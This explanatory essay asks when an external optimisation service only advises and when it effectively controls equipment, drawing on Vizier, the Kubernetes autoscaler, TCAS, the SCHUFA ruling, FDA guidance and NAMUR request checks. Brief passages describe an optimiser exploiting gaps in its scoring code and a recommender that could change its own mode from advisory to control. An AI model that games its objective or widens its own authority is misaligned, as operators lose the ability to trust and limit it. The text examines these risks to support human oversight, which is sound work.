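# Advice and authority: how autonomous systems limit what an external optimisation service can do

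## What an optimisation service does

An optimisation service is software that runs separately from the system it serves and uses past results to propose settings or experiments expected to improve a stated objective. Engineers use such services to tune the training of machine-learning models, choose the next recipe in a chemistry laboratory, and choose water temperatures and fan speeds in large cooling plants, such as those at Google's data centres. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one in which the automated system also carries out and analyses the experiments. A suggestion is a single proposal from an optimisation service that has not yet been accepted.

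People use this kind of software when it is easier to try settings on a system than to calculate their effects. For example, there is no usable formula for a particular cooling plant's electricity use at every combination of settings, but anyone with access can change a setting and read the meter. Engineers call such a system a black box, meaning that the optimiser has only the chosen inputs and the measured outputs to work with.

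### Three rounds in a cooling plant

One example is a plant that cools a hall full of computers. Its operators can change the temperature of the chilled water, from 5 to 15 °C, and the speed of the fans that blow air across the cold pipes, from 40 to 100 per cent. Both are setpoints, target values that a lower-level controller tries to hold by moving valves and motors. The objective, the quantity to improve, is the electricity saved compared with the plant's old settings. The constraint, a condition that every acceptable result must meet, is that the warmest air in the hall must not exceed 27 °C. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they assume that the weather and the heat from the computers stay the same.

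| | Water setpoint | Fan speed | Power | Saving | Warmest air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 7 °C | 80% | 500 kW | 0 kW | 23.0 °C |
| Round 1 | 9 °C | 80% | 470 kW | 30 kW | 24.2 °C |
| Round 2 | 9 °C | 70% | 445 kW | 55 kW | 25.3 °C |
| Round 3 | 10.5 °C | 60% | 404 kW | 96 kW | 27.6 °C |

In each round, the service suggests a pair of settings, the plant runs them until the readings settle, the plant's software reports the result, and the service updates its predictions before suggesting the next pair.

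Round three saved the most electricity but broke the constraint. The service's next suggestion depends on what the plant's software reports. If it sends back only the power reading, the service records its best result so far and may well suggest even warmer water and slower fans. If it reports that the settings were unacceptable, the service searches elsewhere. Either way, the hall has already overheated. The permitted ranges for water and fans did not prevent this because the limit applies to a result, not a setting. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty in experimental work. A constraint can depend on the same unknown mechanism as the objective, so sometimes only a real experiment reveals whether a setting was allowable.

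### How the software picks the next suggestion

Trying every combination of settings would take far too long, so the service fits a surrogate model to the results so far. This is a statistical model that quickly predicts the result of any given settings. A good surrogate also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small near settings the plant has already run and large far from them. The service must therefore balance using known good settings (exploitation) against trying new ones that might turn out better or worse (exploration).

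Suppose that after round two the service compares two candidates. For water at 9.5 °C and fans at 70 per cent, the surrogate predicts a saving of 60 kW with an uncertainty of 4 kW. For water at 10.5 °C and fans at 60 per cent, it predicts 58 kW with an uncertainty of 15 kW. One common rule scores each candidate as

predicted value + (weight × uncertainty)

and suggests the one with the highest score. With a weight of 1.8 the cautious candidate scores 60 + 1.8 × 4 = 67.2 and the adventurous one scores 58 + 1.8 × 15 = 85. So the plant receives the second pair of settings, which the model expects to be slightly worse, because it could be a great deal better. It could also overheat the hall, and the sum contains no term for that.

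This procedure is called Bayesian optimisation. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which typically assumes that similar settings give similar results and assigns probabilities to the curves that could plausibly fit the data. The scoring rule is called the acquisition function. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for objectives that take minutes or hours to evaluate and depend on fewer than 20 continuous quantities, and notes that it tolerates noisy measurements. Laboratory work often fits that description. According to Yu and colleagues, a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, and each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. When a single trial takes that much time and money, it is worth using some computation to choose it well.

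Bayesian optimisation, in its basic form, looks for one good set of settings, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action from the current readings. Training adjusts that rule according to the rewards that follow over time. This suits continual control, where the weather and the computers' heat output change and each action affects the situation the next one has to deal with. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviews studies of cooling by reinforcement learning, which reported savings of roughly 7 to 27 per cent. Of the 28 control studies of all kinds in the review, 18 tested their method only in simulated data centres and 5 tested it on real equipment. One person coded those studies from their abstracts, so the exact share is uncertain, but simulation probably is more common.

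### Vizier: optimisation offered as a service

By 2017 Google had turned this kind of software into an internal service that its engineers could call from their own programs. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the system and explains that it is named after a high official who advises rulers. By 2024 Vizier had tuned more than 70 million objectives across the company, according to *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

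In Vizier, a study is one optimisation run over a set of allowed values, a trial is one list of settings to evaluate, and a worker is the process that evaluates it. The basic client program needs only a few lines of code. It opens a study, then repeatedly asks for a trial, runs it and reports the measurements until the study ends. The user writes the code that runs the trial. Golovin and colleagues label the workers "provided and owned by the user" in their diagram of the system.

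Google later released an open-source version, in addition to the internal one and another for its cloud customers. *Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) describes the exchange in more detail. The client requests suggestions, and the server starts computing them and returns a ticket. The client checks the ticket until the suggestions are ready, then collects them, takes its measurements and sends those back. Users decide when to request suggestions, how to evaluate them and when to report the results. An evaluation can take from seconds to weeks.

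The cloud version is now called Agent Platform Vizier, following a 2026 rebranding covered in Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026). The division of work has not changed. Google Cloud tells customers in its current documentation that the service suggests values for each trial "but it does not run trials for you". In a worked example in Google Cloud's *Create Agent Platform Vizier studies*, the service suggests 0.1 for a toy problem, the customer's code squares it, and the customer sends back 0.01.

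The optimisation loop can include people. Golovin and colleagues used Vizier to improve a chocolate-chip cookie recipe for Google's cafés, adjusting settings that included baking time, temperature and the amounts of ingredients such as butter, flour and cayenne. Contractors baked the suggested recipes about twice a week for several weeks, café-goers rated the cookies in a survey, and the combined scores went back to Vizier. The head chefs could alter a recipe only if they strongly believed it necessary, and they noted each change. Vizier lets users correct a trial afterwards, so a score can be recorded against the recipe as baked rather than the one Vizier suggested.

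Some recipes could not work at all because dough with very little butter fell apart. Vizier's default algorithm gives such a trial an artificial bad score, but only if the client marks it infeasible. The score is set below the worst real result by half the difference between the worst and best results. In the cooling example, the earlier savings were 0, 30 and 55 kW, so round three would score 0 − 0.5 × 55 = −27.5 if the rule were applied directly (the real algorithm rescales the numbers first). The search would then move away from that trial, even though it saved 96 kW.

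The default algorithm also uses the relatively large weight of 1.8 from the example above. Song and colleagues explain in their 2024 report that a plain search with this weight would run many of its early trials in the corners of the search space, where data is scarcest. For the cooling plant, one corner is water at 15 °C with the fans at 40 per cent. Vizier therefore penalises candidates that lie too far from settings already tried. The permitted distance starts at a fifth of each setting's range and grows without limit. The penalty helps Vizier use its trials well, but it does not protect equipment. In round three, the hall overheated even though the settings stayed within the starting distance of 2 °C and 12 percentage points of fan speed.

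Newer services keep the same split even when their suggestions are far more elaborate. AlphaEvolve, which Google opened to all its cloud customers in July 2026, proposes whole programs instead of settings. The customer writes and hosts the code that scores them and, according to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, is responsible for that code's networking, security and access controls. In the launch announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), an engineering director at the software company JetBrains says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

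### What "external" adds

An engineer could run the same algorithm inside the plant, as part of its control software. Moving the algorithm outside changes several things but does not affect the quality of the mathematics.

The optimiser and the system it tunes have different owners. Golovin and colleagues count it as an advantage of a managed service that Google can upgrade it without any effort from users, and they designed Vizier so that it can switch algorithms in the middle of a study. This is convenient for tuning a machine-learning model, but a plant operator might not welcome it, since suggestions that stayed close to familiar settings last month could move further from them this month with no change at the plant.

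The two sides also depend on a network link, which can fail. Vizier handles crashes well. It can restart the computation from its database after a server crash, and it gives a restarted worker the same suggestion again after a client crash. A calculation interrupted in this way loses only time, but the computers served by a cooling plant go on producing heat, so something on site has to choose the plant's settings until the link returns. Repeating a suggestion can also waste materials as well as electricity if the task is a chemical reaction rather than a calculation.

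Vizier receives only settings and measurements, not everything that happens in a plant, and Golovin and colleagues assume that the relation between the two stays fixed during a study. That assumption failed in their own cookie experiment. They used results from small batches to guide large-scale baking, where the dough happened to sit for longer, which made recipes with cayenne taste much spicier. Waiting time was not among the settings, so the software could not connect it with the scores. Similarly, a technician in a cooling plant might shut down a pump for repair. Power use would fall, and the surrogate would attribute the saving to whatever water temperature was being tested at the time.

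Finally, an optimiser improves only the number it is given as an objective, and that number may come from someone who never works a shift at the plant, such as an energy manager or a supplier. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warns customers that the search will exploit anything the scoring code fails to measure, for example by producing fast programs with subtle errors that the tests miss. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's users to make correctness a condition that a candidate must pass, rather than part of the score, where speed could outweigh it. The same problem arises in cooling. Ullah and colleagues found that none of their 28 control studies accounted for water use, so a controller built to those objectives could save electricity by using more water and still be rated an improvement.

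### The parts, and the open question

Because of these differences, an external optimiser rarely connects directly to a machine. A full arrangement has six parts, although in a small laboratory one program or person may fill several roles.

| Part | What it does | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation service | Proposes settings on the basis of past results | A supplier's software in a distant data centre |
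| Request check | Accepts, changes or refuses each suggestion before it reaches equipment | A program on site that compares each suggestion with agreed limits |
| Executing system | Carries out the action | The plant controller |
| Equipment | Does the physical work | Chillers, pumps and fans |
| Fallback controller | Takes over when the service fails, is off or has no acceptable suggestion | The old rule: water at 7 °C, fans at 80 per cent |
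| Responsible person | Answers for what the equipment does, and can stop it | The operator in charge of the plant |

The suggest-and-report loop does not settle who decides whether a suggestion is carried out. In the sample program that Golovin and colleagues print, the line that runs a trial comes directly after the line that fetches it, so whoever wrote the program has agreed in advance to every suggestion. In the cookie kitchens, a head chef reviewed recipes before they were baked. Vizier had the same advisory role in both cases, which leaves the question to every plant and laboratory that connects to such a service.

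## The difference between advice and authority to act

Advice is one input to someone else's decision. Suppose the optimisation service suggests water at 10.5 °C, and the operator considers the weather, the maintenance schedule and the temperature of the hall before changing anything. The suggestion is advice, however good it is and however often she takes it. The service has authority to act if the plant carries out its suggestions without anyone else deciding whether to.

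Automatic limits narrow this authority without removing it. A request check might refuse any water setpoint above 12 °C, but it doesn't assess whether 10.5 °C is a good choice today. The service still chooses the setpoint within that limit. If a second program weighed each suggestion against other proposals and chose among them, the service would be advising that program.

### Raz: a directive replaces the recipient's own weighing

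Philosophers have studied this distinction mostly in relation to governments and laws. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz says the central problem is what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer depends on what kind of reason an order gives the person who receives it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to do something. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe that a patient has a disease, while a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a reason to drive no faster than that. Most theorists agree that a legitimate directive is a content-independent reason, meaning that it binds because of who issued it, not because of what it requires. A driver who thinks 60 would be just as safe still has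 the same reason to keep to 55.

On Raz's account, a directive is both a reason to do an act and a reason not to act on certain other considerations for or against it. He calls the second an exclusionary reason. Suppose a plant manager tells the operator to keep the water at 9 °C tonight, and the operator believes that 10 °C would save more electricity. If the instruction were only a strong reason to keep the water at 9 °C, a large enough saving could outweigh it. For Raz, the operator may still believe that 10 °C is better but should not act on that belief.

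The exclusion can cover only some reasons. In the Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. So the operator in the cooling plant should ignore the extra saving but can still respond if the hall approaches 27 °C. Some philosophers reject exclusion and describe directives simply as very forceful reasons.

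Raz's account groups some advice with directives. In *Requiem for a Concept*, Michael Moore includes both deference to an expert's advice and obedience to judges and umpires among the things Raz hoped to explain with exclusionary reasons. Someone who knows little about medicine may sensibly let a doctor's opinion replace their own. This does not give the doctor authority over their actions, because they can believe the doctor and still decide what to do about the illness.

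A suggestion from an optimisation service usually rests on a prediction (this setting will save about 60 kW) and proposes an action (use this setting). An operator who fully trusts the prediction still decides whether to act on it, and may refuse, for example, because technicians are working in the hall or because the objective leaves out the plant's water use.

A plant controller has no reasons of its own to set aside. It holds the water at 10.5 °C because that number is stored as its setpoint, regardless of who wrote it or why. This is a literal form of content-independence, and the fixed range of permitted values corresponds to a limited scope. But Raz was asking when people ought to obey, whereas a controller carries out commands from anyone with access to it, including an intruder. For machines, therefore, the power to have an output carried out is separate from the right to that power.

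### Aghion and Tirole: the right to decide and control over decisions

The difference between advice and authority is less clear with people, because someone can have the final say and hardly ever use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model around this observation. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often limited control of it.

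In the model, an agent looks for projects and recommends one to a principal, who can always overrule the recommendation. The principal learns enough to judge the projects for herself with probability E, and the agent finds one to recommend with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks what she prefers. If she is not, she does best to accept the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

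(1 − E) × e

although the right to decide never leaves the principal.

How much the principal checks depends on how good the recommendations are. If her best project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, she keeps checking until

(1 − α × e) × B = the cost of a little more checking

A high α lowers the left-hand side, so she checks less.

Suppose the principal operates a cooling plant and the agent is an optimisation service that always has a suggestion, so that e = 1. Suppose also that the effort needed to check a little more rises in proportion to the amount already checked, and that she would check everything if the suggestions were worthless. If the suggestions are worth half as much to her as the best available settings, she judges for herself 50 per cent of the time. If they are worth 90 per cent as much, she does so only 10 per cent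 of the time and accepts the other 90 per cent of suggestions unchecked. If she then has to watch three such plants instead of one, the share she judges for herself falls to about 3 per cent. The service now has nearly complete control, although her job description and the software's permissions have not changed.

The numbers are invented, but it follows from the model that a better adviser gets less scrutiny and so more real authority. Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal is more likely to accept a proposal unexamined when the decision is urgent. Their model differs from this case in that their agent is a person who works harder when the boss interferes less, whereas an optimiser searches just as hard either way. The conflict of interest still applies, because a service can pursue an objective that only partly matches what the plant needs.

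### Four tests

Raz's account and the economic model both suggest judging an arrangement by more than its label. The answers to four questions usually show how much authority a service has.

1. **Who can write to the equipment?** If the service's own account can change the water setpoint, nothing else has to happen before a suggestion takes effect. If only the operator's account can, every suggestion waits for a person or another program.
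2. **What happens if nobody responds?** An operator may be at lunch when a suggestion arrives. In some arrangements it expires. In others the plant applies it after ten minutes unless someone objects, and then silence counts as agreement.
3. **Who can refuse, and when?** A refusal before the change prevents it. A refusal afterwards can only reverse it, if it is reversible. It also matters whether the person has the time, the information and the permission to refuse.
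4. **Who can change the limits?** If the supplier can raise the highest permitted water temperature from 12 to 15 °C in a software update, the limit restricts the service only for as long as the supplier leaves it alone. The same goes for the switch between advisory mode and direct control.

The answers can point in different directions, and some of the most instructive cases are ones where they do.

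### One recommender, five modes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs on a group of computers, called a cluster. It places each copy of a program in a unit called a pod and reserves processor time and memory for it, in an amount called the pod's request. A request that is too small can make the program run slowly or crash for lack of memory, and one that is too large wastes money. An optional add-on, the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, calculates better requests from past use. It is simpler than the Bayesian optimiser in the cooling example, but it also proposes settings based on results.

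Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes three components. The recommender analyses a program's past use of processor time and memory, including peaks and any crashes from lack of memory, and stores a target with lower and upper bounds. The admission controller intercepts requests to create new pods and can write the target into them. The updater compares running pods with the recommendations and can change the pods. Whoever sets up the autoscaler chooses a mode, which determines whether the admission controller and updater act on the recommendations.

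| Mode | New pods | Pods already running |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Keep their owner's figures | Stay as they are |
| Initial | Start with the recommended figures | Stay as they are |
| Recreate | Start with the recommended figures | The updater shuts them down, and their replacements start with the new figures |
| InPlaceOrRecreate | Start with the recommended figures | The updater changes them while they run if it can, and otherwise shuts them down |
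| InPlace (experimental) | Start with the recommended figures | The updater changes them while they run, or waits and tries again |

Suppose a program has reserved 500 MB of memory and the recommender suggests 900 MB. In Off mode, the suggestion appears in a status field for an engineer to read. In Initial mode, the running pod keeps its 500 MB, but the next one starts with 900 MB. In Recreate mode, if the gap is large enough, the updater shuts down a working pod so that its replacement can have 900 MB. The recommender does the same calculation in all three modes, so its authority depends on how the rest of the system uses the result.

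The consequences of a mistaken recommendation depend on the mode. Microsoft warns customers of its Kubernetes service that the autoscaler may recommend more resources than the cluster has available, in which case the pod cannot run. In Off mode the recommendation is only displayed, but in Recreate mode the autoscaler could replace a working pod with one that cannot start. Microsoft advises new users to begin in Off mode in their production clusters and watch the recommendations for a while before choosing a mode that applies them.

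In Initial mode, every new pod starts with the latest recommendations, not only those created when a program is first installed, as the name suggests. If a computer in the cluster fails and Kubernetes starts replacement pods elsewhere, those pods use the latest recommendations too, so an accidental failure can determine when the new figures take effect.

In Google's version, the default mode is Auto, which works essentially like Recreate, according to Google Cloud's *Vertical Pod autoscaling*. An engineer who sets up the autoscaler without specifying a mode has therefore given it authority over running programs without choosing to. Even in Off mode, an engineer can switch on Google's "startup boost", which temporarily gives a new pod more processor time. The boost then starts from the owner's figure rather than the recommendation, so the recommender is still only advising, but another part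 of the same product is changing the pod.

No one approves individual changes in Recreate mode, but engineers can restrict them beforehand by setting a minimum and a maximum. With a maximum of 800 MB, the program in the example would get 800 MB. Google's version also stores the figure that the autoscaler would have recommended without those limits, here 900 MB, so engineers can see it while keeping the limits in place. Google Cloud notes that this figure has no effect on what the pod receives.

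The fourth test is the most important here. The mode and the bounds are set in a few lines of a configuration file, and anyone with permission to edit it can turn an adviser into a controller by replacing one word. A team that uses Off mode as a safeguard therefore depends on which people and programs have that permission. If the recommender had it, Off mode would offer little protection, because the recommender could change the mode itself.

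### "It can be refused, therefore it is only advice"

Suppliers of recommendations often have good reason to call them advice, because responsibility then stays with the customer. They argue that an output has authority only if it determines what is done. Because the customer can refuse a recommendation, it determines nothing until the customer agrees, so they conclude that it is advice.

The argument works for a recommendation in Off mode, where nothing happens until an engineer copies the figure across, but it is too broad as a general rule. An engineer can also switch the autoscaler from Recreate back to Off at any time, and a plant operator can unplug an optimiser that has direct control. If being able to stop a service made its outputs advice, hardly any machine would have authority. The word "can" in the argument is also ambiguous. It might mean that a person is physically able to refuse,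 that the rules permit refusal, or that the person is in a position to know when refusal is right. Aircraft, banks and hospitals provide examples of these three meanings.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely within well under a minute, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. On most aircraft TCAS cannot move the controls, and if the pilots do nothing, the aircraft carries on as before. By the first two tests, TCAS on these aircraft is an adviser.

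On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on converging courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died. The German investigators listed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS among the causes.

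The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air travel, has since stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is very close to a directive in Raz's sense. The pilots climb because TCAS has issued the advisory, and the rule excludes both their own view of the traffic and the controller's. The exclusion is limited, since they may still refuse an advisory if following it would fly the aircraft into the ground.

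Raz held that authority is justified when people do better at acting on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment. The authority of TCAS over flight crews can be justified in this way. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. This works only if both crews comply, and a crew that stops to weigh the instruction can disrupt the coordination without knowing that it took place.

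The pilots can physically refuse, but in nearly every case they are not permitted to. A person under a strict duty to comply acts more like part of the executing system than like someone taking advice. On some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, which is a smaller change than it seems because the pilots already had little to decide. Rules and training can therefore give a service authority to act, as cables and passwords can. If a cooling plant requires its staff to enter every suggested setpoint within five minutes, it has given its optimiser direct control, with the staff relaying the settings.

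No rule obliged German banks to follow the credit scores at issue in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the decisions, an almost pure example of the argument from refusal.

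EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, but it was less clear whether it was a decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out in an analysis of the case. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was insufficient. It held that producing the score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

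The Court also considered what would follow if it accepted SCHUFA's view. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because the bank would be the one deciding. The bank generally does not know how the score was produced, so OQ would in effect lose the right to an explanation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends the law to the service that supplies a score, not just the lender that uses it.

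In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the banks had formal authority and SCHUFA had most of the real authority. A supplier cannot tell from its own product whether it is giving advice or making a decision, because the same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically and advice at another that treats it as one factor among several.

However, the Court's evidence has a weakness as a general test, because a high rate of agreement does not prove that the customer has stopped thinking. A bank that examined every application thoroughly might reject nearly all the same people, because both parties were looking at similar facts. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to lose. With an optimiser, what the operator does with bad suggestions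 would be more informative than how many suggestions she accepts overall. The ruling concerns personal data and people's rights, so it does not apply to the water temperature in a cooling plant. It is useful here because the Court decided that an unused power to refuse was not enough.

A doctor may have every right to reject a computer's recommendation but no good way of telling whether to. US law addresses this problem through an exemption, introduced in 2016, that frees some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional and enable that professional to review the basis for them independently, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely mainly on them.

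The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley described the 6 January version as an incremental update. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law.

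The FDA recommends that makers state which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how well it performed in clinical studies, and that they explain its method in plain language. It also recommends that the output identify any missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. A doctor with this information can find grounds for disagreeing with the software. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar line between "hard" information, which the recipient can verify at once, and "soft" information, which she has to take on trust.

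An explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the condition of independent review, and it notes that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act urgently. In one of its examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against it. If the same program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would keep it under oversight, even though the doctor would have the same right to disagree.

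The number of options matters less than it might seem. The FDA normally treats a specific instruction differently from a list of choices, but it does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation can leave a doctor more room for judgment than a list of ten if the doctor doesn't know how the software ranked the list.

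Classifying a program as a device does not give it authority to act, because the FDA is only deciding which products to regulate. The program might do no more than display a warning. But the agency's question is also useful in other settings. In the third round of the cooling example, the service suggested water at 10.5 °C and fans at 60 per cent. An operator who saw only those two numbers could have refused them but would have had no particular reason to. She would have had a reason if the screen had also shown that the plant had never run with such warm water or such slow fans, and that the service had not forecast the hall's temperature. She would also have needed more than a few seconds to think about it.

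### What a right to refuse is worth

The argument from refusal is partly right. An operator who approves every suggestion without looking still has a power that an operator locked out of the system lacks, because she can start paying attention tomorrow without anyone rewriting the software. She may also notice a wild suggestion, such as water at 15 °C in a heatwave, even if she misses subtle ones. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who deliberately leave small matters to others and step in on important ones. They distinguish this from accepting proposals out of ignorance, although the two can look the same from outside for months.

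A suggestion counts as advice only if someone can refuse it and must agree before it takes effect. That person also needs enough time and information to judge the suggestion, and permission to act on that judgment. If any of these conditions is missing, the service has some authority, regardless of how the contract describes its role.

The requirement that agreement come first matters because the power to stop an action halfway is weaker than the power to refuse it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which the agent starts without approval and the principal can intervene later at a cost. The principal then intervenes only when the loss from carrying on exceeds that cost. Suppose a laboratory's optimiser starts a chemical reaction, and stopping it would waste €2,000 of material. A chemist who notices an hour later that another recipe would have been worth €500 more will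 let the reaction run, but would have refused it if asked beforehand.

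## How a suggestion is checked before it becomes an action

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemical and similar plants, has published two recommendations on how a request check can work. NE 178 covers individual requests, such as one to close a valve, and NE 194 covers programs that write setpoints continuously.

### One way out and another way back

A chemical plant's control software traditionally forms a closed stack, with sensors and valves at the bottom and production planning near the top. Pakala and Diedrich explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* that connecting new technology to the stack has meant modifying or replacing equipment and software at several levels. An earlier recommendation, NE 175, published in July 2020, leaves the stack unchanged and adds a side channel. Data leaves the plant through a data diode, a one-way connection,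 so an outside optimiser can read the plant's temperatures but cannot send a setpoint back through it.

With only that channel, the optimiser is an adviser, and someone at the plant has to enter its suggestions by hand. NE 178, "Verification of Request", adds a separate channel for sending suggestions back to the plant. *MTP and NOA* (2021), by NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, listed it as due soon, but NAMUR's catalogue dates it 10 March 2025. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) write that nobody has fully implemented the mechanism in industry, although ABB and Emerson offer proprietary solutions. They built a working version for a small modular plant in a laboratory.

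### The steps of a request

NE 178 sets out six steps in a fixed order and leaves open how to program them. In the system that Zhao and colleagues built, a request to run a stirrer motor at 700 revolutions per minute (rpm), in a unit called HC10, passes through them like this:

1. Authentication and authorisation. The system establishes who sent the request and what that sender may change. The sender's software presents a digital certificate, and the user supplies a name and password. On the laboratory's access list, an operator called Alice may adjust flow rates in HC10 but not motor speeds, so her request to change the speed fails here even with the right password.
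2. Request verification. A list of true-or-false rules, which the plant's owner writes, tests whether the request is complete and valid. The sample rules require a description, a positive priority number, at least one parameter and a stated change. One false answer is enough for a refusal.
3. Mapping. The sender describes the change in general terms ("motor speed configuration"), and the system looks up which values in the control software that means. The optimiser does not need to know the plant's internal names. The system refuses any kind of change missing from the lookup table, so the table is also a complete list of what an outsider can ask for.
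4. Propagation. The request waits in a queue, ordered by priority, which survives a power failure.
5. Acceptance. The system reads the plant's present state. The sample rules require key personnel to be present, the unit to be available and idle, and no warnings to be active.
6. Mapping verification. The system calculates the final value and compares it with a limit, here 2,000 rpm. The request for 700 rpm passes, and the system writes the new value to the plant's control server.

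The last two steps come after the queue because the plant can change while a request waits. Suppose a sender asks for a 30 per cent increase while the motor runs at 1,500 rpm. The result would be 1,950 rpm, which is within the limit. If another request raises the speed to 1,600 rpm in the meantime, the same increase would give 2,080 rpm, which is over the limit, so the system refuses the increase.

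These steps don't test whether the suggestion is still a good one. A water temperature calculated for a cool morning might leave the queue on a hot afternoon and still fall within the permitted range. Each request records when it was created, but none of the sample rules rejects old requests, so an owner who wanted suggestions to expire would have to add a rule.

At the acceptance step, the sample rule requires only that key personnel be present, not that they agree to the change. According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate this step and keep people out of it. A request that passes every test therefore takes effect without anyone deciding on it, so the arrangement is direct control within limits.

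Every step can produce feedback for the sender, and the system logs it so that engineers can trace what happened to a request. The feedback should report progress without revealing the plant's internal workings, according to Valve World Expo's summary of NE 178. In one of the laboratory tests, however, the refusal message stated that key personnel were not present. Sending that message unchanged to an outside supplier would reveal that the plant was short of staff. A message that said only "refused" would avoid this but give the optimiser very little to learn from.

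A request can contain several changes, and NE 178 allows the system to execute them only if all of them are possible. Suppose the service for the cooling plant suggests water at 12 °C with the fans at 90 per cent, but the fans cannot go above 70 per cent because one is under repair. Changing only the water temperature would give the hall warmer water without the extra air meant to compensate for it, so the check refuses both changes. Even when the check accepts a whole request, the equipment may not carry out all of it. A connection could fail after the first value arrives and before the second, so the plant needs a way to detect this and reverse the first change.

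Zhao and colleagues tested their system with one valid request and seven cases that it should stop, and it handled all eight correctly. Operators triggered the requests by hand because the cloud optimiser was not yet connected. One of the seven was an attempt to fetch a request from an empty queue. The tests show that each step catches an example of the fault it was built to catch. They give little evidence of how often the rules would block a useful suggestion or let through a harmful one.

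### Closing the inlet of a water tank

Pakala and Diedrich worked from a draft of NE 178, and their version has no queue. Their example is a tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. The tank's own controller keeps the water level between a minimum and a maximum by closing the inlet and opening the outlet just below the maximum, and doing the reverse just above the minimum.

An outside application may only ask to open or close the inlet. Suppose an unforeseen event forces the supply to stop, perhaps permanently, and the application asks to close the inlet. The owner's rule then requires the level in the tank to be above the average of its two limits. If the limits were 20 and 80 cm, for example, the level would have to be above 50 cm.

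The first of two servers confirms that this application may make this request and translates it into an instruction to close the inlet valve. A second server, which never communicates with the application directly, finds the switch for that valve in the plant's software and reads the level. At 46 cm, the second server refuses the instruction and reports the failure to the first, which informs the application. At 57 cm, it closes both valves, one after the other.

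The application asked to close only the inlet, but it makes sense to close the outlet too. If the tank had been draining, the level would have kept falling towards 20 cm, and the tank's own controller would then have reopened the inlet. A request that passes every check can still be undone by another program that controls the same valve.

The example also shows that refusing is not always the safe choice. The rule protects the water reserve, but if the reason for closing the inlet were contamination in the supply, a refusal at 46 cm would keep dirty water flowing into the tank. The check compares a level with a number and ignores the reason for the request. It can protect only against dangers the owner has listed, and choosing limits that cover them is a separate problem.

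### Programs that write setpoints continuously

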